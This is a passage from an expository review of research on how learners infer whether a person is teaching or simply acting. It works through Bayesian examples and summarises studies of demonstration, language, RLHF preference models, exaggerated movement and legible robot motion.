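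In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) give language models a task used in this research. The teacher sees the path a learner took through a network of points with rewards attached, then decides what to reveal about the network. A careful teacher works out from the path which connections the learner doesn't know, while a less careful one might just point out the biggest reward, whether or not the learner already knows about it.

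A pedagogic learner infers too much from a teacher who follows such a rule of thumb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks there is an even chance that the network has a useful shortcut he hasn't found. If there is one, a careful teacher reveals it 80% of the time. In all other cases, she points out the biggest reward. When his teacher points out the biggest reward, he assumes she is careful and lowers the probability of a shortcut to 17%. But if half of all teachers point out the biggest reward whether or not there is a shortcut, the correct figure is 38%. He is too confident that there is nothing else to find, like the children who stopped exploring the squeaky toy.

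### Teachers who listen

A teacher who starts with the wrong idea of a learner can correct it if the learner responds. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci et al., 2024) models this process and tests the model in two online experiments with 312 adults. In the first, teachers took account of what learners already knew when choosing examples, and adjusted the examples in response to feedback. In the second, learners gave more feedback when the teacher's examples didn't match their background knowledge.

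In the block machine example, suppose the teacher is 90% sure that the learner is only wondering which blocks matter, and sees a 10% chance that he is also wondering about distance. She expects him to look puzzled by her examples 20% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. After one puzzled look, she gives the second possibility a probability of 31%. After two, she gives it 64% and has good reason to move the blocks apart.

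The teacher chose her first examples based on a mistaken picture of the learner. A pedagogic learner who assumes that she understood him from the start will give those examples too much weight, though his error should shrink as she adjusts to him. Adjusting is harder for her if the learner gives no feedback.

Teachers ask questions as well as giving instructions. *Ask or Tell* models a teacher who has to balance the two when she is unsure what her student knows, and compares this model with people who taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks. A learner who assumes that everything the teacher does is meant to inform him could draw the wrong conclusion from a question. If she holds up a red block to check whether he knows where it goes, he may think she is telling him to use it next.

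### Showing, telling and what each person can see

Teachers and learners may also see different things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) studied this in *Show or Tell?* with a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. The learner saw each object's shape and colour. The teacher saw how many points each object was worth, and some teachers also saw its shape and colour. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a written message or played the same round while the learner watched.

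| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the points |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

The figures are average final scores for 164 pairs. People who played alone averaged 59 without teaching and 168 when they could see the points. Messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours were therefore no better than no teaching, while demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not teachers could see them.

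Teachers who shared the learner's view wrote messages like "pink is high positive". The others had to refer to particular objects or places, as in "top left corner is the best". This helps the learner only a little, because the next round has different objects in that corner. A learner who assumes the teacher is ideal, and so says only what will be useful later, may mistakenly go to the top left again.

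The demonstrators rarely did anything that looked like teaching. Their points didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to show what it was worth, or even collected a bad one, but most of them played for the highest score. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found the same in a similar game where each object added or subtracted one point. In one experiment, 75% of the 1,430 demonstrations earned the most points possible. These people may still have been trying to teach, because the best-scoring path can also be a clear lesson, but a literal model would describe many of their demonstrations well.

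A learner who assumes a demonstrator is teaching when she is only playing for points draws conclusions that are too strong. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that all triangles are good or that only solid ones are. The demonstrator collects the four nearest triangles, which are all solid, and runs out of time before reaching a hollow one. If she was playing for points, she would have done this under either rule, so the learner should stay at 50%. A pedagogic learner reasons that if hollow triangles were also good, she could have collected one to show it. With an exponent of 1, he becomes 75% sure that only solid triangles are good.

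The later experiments also tested when language has an advantage over demonstration. In the first, 208 pairs taught and learned rules at three levels of difficulty, from a single feature, such as "blue objects are good", to combinations of shape, colour and fill. Learners learned the rules more accurately from messages than from demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became harder (p < 0.001 for the interaction). People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.045).

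In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers again couldn't see the objects' features, which badly hurt teaching by message but not by demonstration. For the harder rules, demonstrators found the game easy while their learners found it hard, so the demonstrators may not have realised how much they were leaving the learners to work out. Sumers and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that teachers could start with demonstrations to convey the general idea and then use language for specific corrections.

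### Changing the person instead of the model

Designers usually respond to such departures by looking for a better model of people. They can also help people behave more like the existing model, as Cakmak and Lopes did by giving brief guidance on choosing demonstrations. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared pairs of short clips of behaviour so that an algorithm could infer a reward function.

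The algorithm needs an assumption about how people compare clips. They might prefer the clip that earns more reward, or the one with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and starts ten steps from a door. In one clip it takes three steps towards the door, and in the other three steps away. Both clips earn −3. But if the robot then goes straight to the door, it will lose 10 points in total in the first case and 16 in the second, so the regret is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second.

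If the algorithm assumes that people add up the reward in each clip, it predicts that they will choose each clip half the time. But a person who judges by regret will almost always choose the first, so the algorithm would wrongly infer that being near the door is rewarding in itself. The robot might then stay there instead of going in.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to bring the preferences people express closer to whichever model the algorithm uses, without changing what people want: showing them the quantities that the model compares, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. All three had significant effects.

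Showing people the quantities is mainly useful in experiments, because calculating them requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to infer. Training people and rewording the question don't have this limitation, but the designer has to match each method to the algorithm, because an algorithm that adds up rewards will misinterpret the judgments of someone who has learned to judge by regret.

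## Telling teaching from acting

Most of the learners described so far assume from the start either that the person is teaching or that she isn't. A learner can instead treat her intent as unknown and infer it, along with her reward function, from her behaviour. Ho and colleagues give the example of an observer who wonders both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him.

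### Two unknowns at once

Bayes' rule extends to both unknowns:

P(R, teaching | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, teaching) × P(R) × P(teaching)

R is the person's reward function, and "teaching" can be true or false. Multiplying the prior on R by the prior on teaching assumes that people are equally likely to teach whatever their reward function is. The learner's belief in a particular reward function is the probability that the person has that reward function and is teaching, plus the probability that the person has it and isn't teaching.

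In the lawn example, suppose the learner starts with even odds that the grass is open and a probability p = 0.6 that the person is teaching. A person who is teaching always crosses the grass when it is open.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After seeing pavement | After seeing grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass open, teaching | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| Grass open, not teaching | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| Grass off limits, teaching | 30% | 50% | 0% |
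| Grass off limits, not teaching | 20% | 33% | 0% |

Suppose the learner initially thinks there is a 60% chance that she is teaching. After seeing her walk on the pavement, the learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/6. If the initial probability of teaching is p, the result is (1 − p) / (3 − p), which is 1/3 for a learner sure that she isn't teaching and 0 for one sure that she is. Seeing her on the pavement also lowers the learner's probability that she is teaching from 60% to 50%, while seeing her walk across the grass would raise it to 75%.

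At p = 0.6 the two fixed assumptions do equally well, with an average squared error of 0.10. The learner that keeps both possibilities open has an error of 0.083. If the person takes the pavement one day and crosses the grass the next, the pedagogic learner has no hypothesis left, but the learner that keeps both possibilities open can still conclude that the grass is open and she isn't teaching.

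The gain depends on how close p is to the true share of teachers. If the learner assumes 0.6 but nobody teaches, its error is 0.188, compared with 0.167 for the literal learner. If everybody teaches, its error is 0.014, compared with 0 for the pedagogic learner. But a learner that assumes 0.6 does better than both the literal and the pedagogic learner when the true share is between 33% and 82%.

### An observer who is unsure

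Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind and gave it people's paths from the tile and jumper games. It had to infer both whether the player was trying to be informative and, depending on the game, the rewards of the tiles or the strength of the jumpers. In both games it rated the paths of people who were showing as more communicative than those of people who were just playing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference was 0.09 for the tiles and 0.17 for the jumpers (p < 0.001 for both).

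People's paths alone therefore give some evidence of their intent, but the differences are small, so the observer would often have remained unsure about a single player. The figure may be larger for the jumpers because they made risky jumps over red tiles, which are hard to explain if a player only wants points.

This result doesn't guarantee that a robot would infer rewards better by considering both possibilities. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted teachers' moves better but did not make their robot more accurate. Their mixture had the same proportions at every move, so the robot could not use a player's early moves to judge whether her later ones were lessons. A learner that tracks one person's intent could do this, but it would still rely on the same model of how people teach.

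People seem to take intent into account. In six experiments on word learning, Bohn and Frank found that listeners draw similar inferences from words and from gazes or pointing gestures. Listeners no longer drew these inferences when the movements before a word were not part of an intentional act of communication.

### How teaching changes a movement

Adults exaggerate their movements as well as their speech when they show infants something. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn published evidence of this "motionese" in 2002. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, describe such demonstrations as slower and more exaggerated than usual, and note that adults made similar changes when teaching xylophone melodies to other adults.

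People exaggerate their movements to teach, but they may also do so to help a partner in a joint task predict them. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018), in *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?*, used a virtual xylophone to test whether people change their movements in the same way for a learner as for a partner. According to the follow-up paper, *Identifying others’ informative intentions from movement kinematics*, the changes were different. A learner who notices exaggeration therefore still has to work out whether the person is teaching or coordinating with a partner.

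Tominaga and colleagues tested whether teachers exaggerate everything or only what they are teaching. Thirty-one pianists played a simple scale as if for an audience and as if for students who already knew the notes. In some rounds the score alternated between smoothly joined notes (legato) and short, separated ones (staccato), and in others between loud and soft passages.

When the pianists taught staccato, they left gaps of 134 milliseconds between notes, compared with 128 when they played for an audience. When they taught loudness, they changed from soft to loud by 24.3 points instead of 20.9, on a scale from 0 to 127. They did not change how smoothly they played while teaching loudness, and they slowed down only when teaching legato and staccato. A second experiment, with 20 pianists and a piece by Clementi, gave much the same results.

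Selective exaggeration helps a learner by showing what the lesson is about. It also means that no single sign identifies a teacher. For example, a listener who relied on slow playing to recognize a lesson would have missed the lessons on loudness.

The changes were also small compared with the differences between pianists. The staccato gaps had a standard deviation of about 20 milliseconds across players, while teaching lengthened them by only 5 or 6 milliseconds. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a listener who heard one performance by a stranger and judged only by the gaps would recognise a lesson about 55% of the time. Someone who knew how that pianist usually played could do better. The experiment had no listeners or real students, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the changes or learn from them.

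### What observers notice

In *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to perform 31 everyday actions, such as pouring water into a glass, and to mime the same actions without touching the objects. A Kinect camera tracked their joints. All the participants believed a woman was watching through a video camera. Half thought she was learning their actions, and the other half thought she was only learning how the experiment worked.

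| Increase when the watcher was learning the actions | Real actions | Mimed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the camera | 4 points | 7 points |
| Distance the hands travelled | 0.21 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Greatest height of the hands | 0.16 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Number of separate movements | 0.18 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Duration | 0.15 SD | 0.22 SD |

These differences are also small compared with the ordinary variation between people, as measured by the standard deviation (SD). The hands also reached a higher top speed in the mimed actions. Demonstrators took longer overall, but not because they did everything slowly.

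Twenty new participants then watched 80 of the videos and judged whether the person had acted for herself or for them. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of the performances meant for a learner and 67% of those the person did for herself. Their judgments depended mainly on eye contact, and the measurements of movement did not help predict them.

When Trujillo and colleagues blurred the faces, another 20 participants were right only 52.5% of the time, which was still better than chance (p = 0.008). People were more likely to think a mimed action was for them if the hands rose higher. For real actions, the movement measurements narrowly failed to predict people's judgments (p = 0.051). The researchers suggest that eye contact shows that someone wants to communicate, while larger movements mainly make the content clearer.

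Even these figures may overstate the observers' ability. The behaviour of the two groups overlapped so much that when the researchers chose 80 of the 2,480 videos, they favoured ones typical of each group. On the other hand, each performer appeared in only two of the chosen videos, so observers had little chance to learn how that person normally moved.

In the lawn example, such judgments would help very little. Suppose a learner starts with p = 0.6 and can also judge the person's manner as accurately as the people who saw faces. If her manner suggested that the walk was for him, he would raise the probability of teaching to 72%, compared with only 62% if he were as accurate as the people who saw blurred faces. Averaged over all cases, the more accurate judgments would reduce his squared error from 0.083 to 0.082. Knowing her intent for certain would reduce it to 0.067.

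Eye contact also affects the person who is moving. Gigliotti reports in *The contribution of eye gaze and movement kinematics* that people amplified their movements less when they couldn't see the observer's eyes, and that their social intention was then harder to identify. People may therefore exaggerate less for a camera that records a demonstration for a machine than for a person whose eyes they can see, although the people in Trujillo and colleagues' experiment did exaggerate for a camera when they thought a learner was behind it.

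### Movements with no practical purpose

People are much better at recognising communication when a movement makes no sense as a practical action. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that observers first look for a practical goal, such as reaching a place or picking something up. If the movement would be unlikely under any such goal, they read it as a message. The model adds up these possibilities:

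P(practical | movement) ∝ P(practical) × [P(movement | goal 1) × P(goal 1) + P(movement | goal 2) × P(goal 2) + …]

In the first experiment, people watched a dot representing a walker and rated how likely it was that the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative people thought it was (correlation 0.80, 0.87 in a replication). Repeating a movement also raised the ratings.

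The same path could lose its meaning when its surroundings changed. When Royka and colleagues added walls that explained the detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 practical walks includes turning back, perhaps to fetch keys, and that half of all walks meant as signals do. Seeing someone turn back then makes the odds that the walk is a signal ten times as high. If a wall forces everyone to turn back, seeing someone do so doesn't change the odds.

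People seem to have called strange paths messages because they preferred that reading when it was available, not because they could think of nothing else. To test this, Royka and colleagues showed the same paths in a setting where communication was unlikely and asked people to explain them. People did not find the stranger paths significantly harder to explain.

The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's. People rated paths that retraced themselves as more communicative than the model did. They gave lower ratings than the model to roundabout paths that stayed in one part of the screen, which at first might have been leading somewhere. Without these two types of path, the correlation rose to 0.90. Royka and colleagues conclude that people expect a signal to show quickly that it has no practical purpose.

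They found the same tendency with real hand movements. In some videos, a woman whose eyes were hidden made ordinary movements, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In others, she made a similar movement three times in a row where it achieved nothing. Viewers had to decide whether anyone else was in the room.

| Viewers who thought someone else was there | Ordinary movement | Displaced and repeated movement |
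|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 95% |
| Tsimane’ (farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon) | 32% | 79% |

These viewers did far better without seeing her eyes than Trujillo and colleagues' observers did with faces visible, probably because the displaced movements had no use except as signals, while pouring water for a learner still fills the glass. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments treat practical and communicative goals as alternatives, although someone who hammers in a nail may also be showing how to use a hammer.

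A learner watching a demonstration therefore has a harder task than someone who sees a wave. The demonstrated action usually has a practical purpose, so checking for one isn't enough. The learner has to ask whether a person with only that purpose would have done it this way.

### Legible and predictable motion

A demonstrator has the reverse problem of choosing a movement that a watcher will understand. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa addressed this for robot arms in *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* (2013), which distinguishes two properties that can conflict. Predictable motion is what a watcher who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets a watcher who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

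Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a person's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The person reaches for the cup on the right. The watcher starts with even odds on the two cups and uses the noisily rational formula, with a temperature equal to 5 cm of extra movement.

| Position when the hand is 20 cm forward | Distance to the right cup | Distance to the left cup | Watcher's belief in the right cup |
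|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right (straight reach) | 20.6 cm | 25.0 cm | 71% |
| 15 cm to the right (wide reach) | 20.6 cm | 32.0 cm | 91% |

The wide reach is more legible because it takes the hand away from the other cup, as the outer route did in the tile experiment with two goals. It makes the movement 4.4 cm longer. A watcher who already knew which cup the person wanted would expect the straight reach and find the wide one odd.

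People make such movements for each other. According to the review *Joint Action*, when only one partner knows the target, she moves her hand higher than necessary so that the other can recognise the target. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, point out that people acting together can communicate through the movements of the task itself, such as lifting a table, whereas words and glances use a separate channel.

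The wide reach is a problem for any test based on inefficiency, because it is inefficient but makes a practical goal clearer instead of ruling one out. A literal learner has to attribute the extra 4.4 cm to carelessness or to something in the reward function, such as a wish to keep away from the space between the cups. If it adopts the second explanation, it will learn a preference that the person doesn't have. A learner that allows for teaching has a better explanation, which is that the person reached wide to make the goal clearer.

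*Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* describes a similar contrast in language. Speakers usually make themselves understood by choosing words that listeners can predict, but someone who has to invent a signal may do better by doing something the listener doesn't expect.

### Clumsiness and invisible lessons

An inefficient action can also be a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that teachers double back on a board of tiles 60% of the time, and careful players who aren't teaching do so 5% of the time. A learner who starts with even odds and sees a player double back becomes 92% sure that the player is teaching. But if half of the players who aren't teaching are clumsy and double back 40% of the time, the learner should be only 73% sure. Royka and colleagues list other causes of inefficiency, including hidden obstacles and additional goals.

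A learner can distinguish emphasis from clumsiness by checking whether the extra effort falls where a teacher would want it. The pianists exaggerated only the technique they were teaching, and a tile player who wants to show that orange is safe has a reason to step on orange again, whereas a clumsy player might double back anywhere. However, the learner doesn't know in advance what is worth emphasising, because that depends on the reward function. With joint inference, the learner considers what a teacher would have emphasised under each candidate reward function. Its conclusions about the reward function and about whether the player is teaching then support each other, so an early mistake can spread. If the learner mistakes a stumble onto orange for a lesson, it becomes more confident both that the player is teaching and that orange is safe.

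Better measurements would solve only part of the problem. *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* presents a toolkit that automatically measures features such as the height of the hands and the number of separate movements. A machine could use these as evidence of intent, but precise measurements can't separate two groups of people who move in nearly the same way. Even ordinary intentions can be hard to recognise in a natural scene. *Adults do not distinguish action intentions based on movement kinematics*, by Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, reports that adults who watched someone grasp an object did not distinguish between grasping it to drink from it and grasping it to put it somewhere.

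Some teaching looks just like ordinary action. In Ying and colleagues' key-and-door game, putting a key on the clearer of two equally convenient trays took no extra effort or odd movement, and a designer who thought only of convenience would have done so half the time. The users could still interpret it as a message because they already expected the designer's help. In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) study how people signal their intentions through efficient actions, which an observer looking for wasted effort would miss. People can also deliberately disguise a message, for example by scratching an eye with a middle finger.

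In the lawn example, the learner can discover whether the person is teaching only if the grass is open. If it is open and she crosses it every day, the probability that she is teaching rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%. If the grass is off limits, a teacher and a literal person both keep to the pavement every day. The probability then falls to 50% after the first walk and climbs back towards 60%, where it started. Watching longer won't reveal her intent, but it will make the learner increasingly sure that the grass is off limits.
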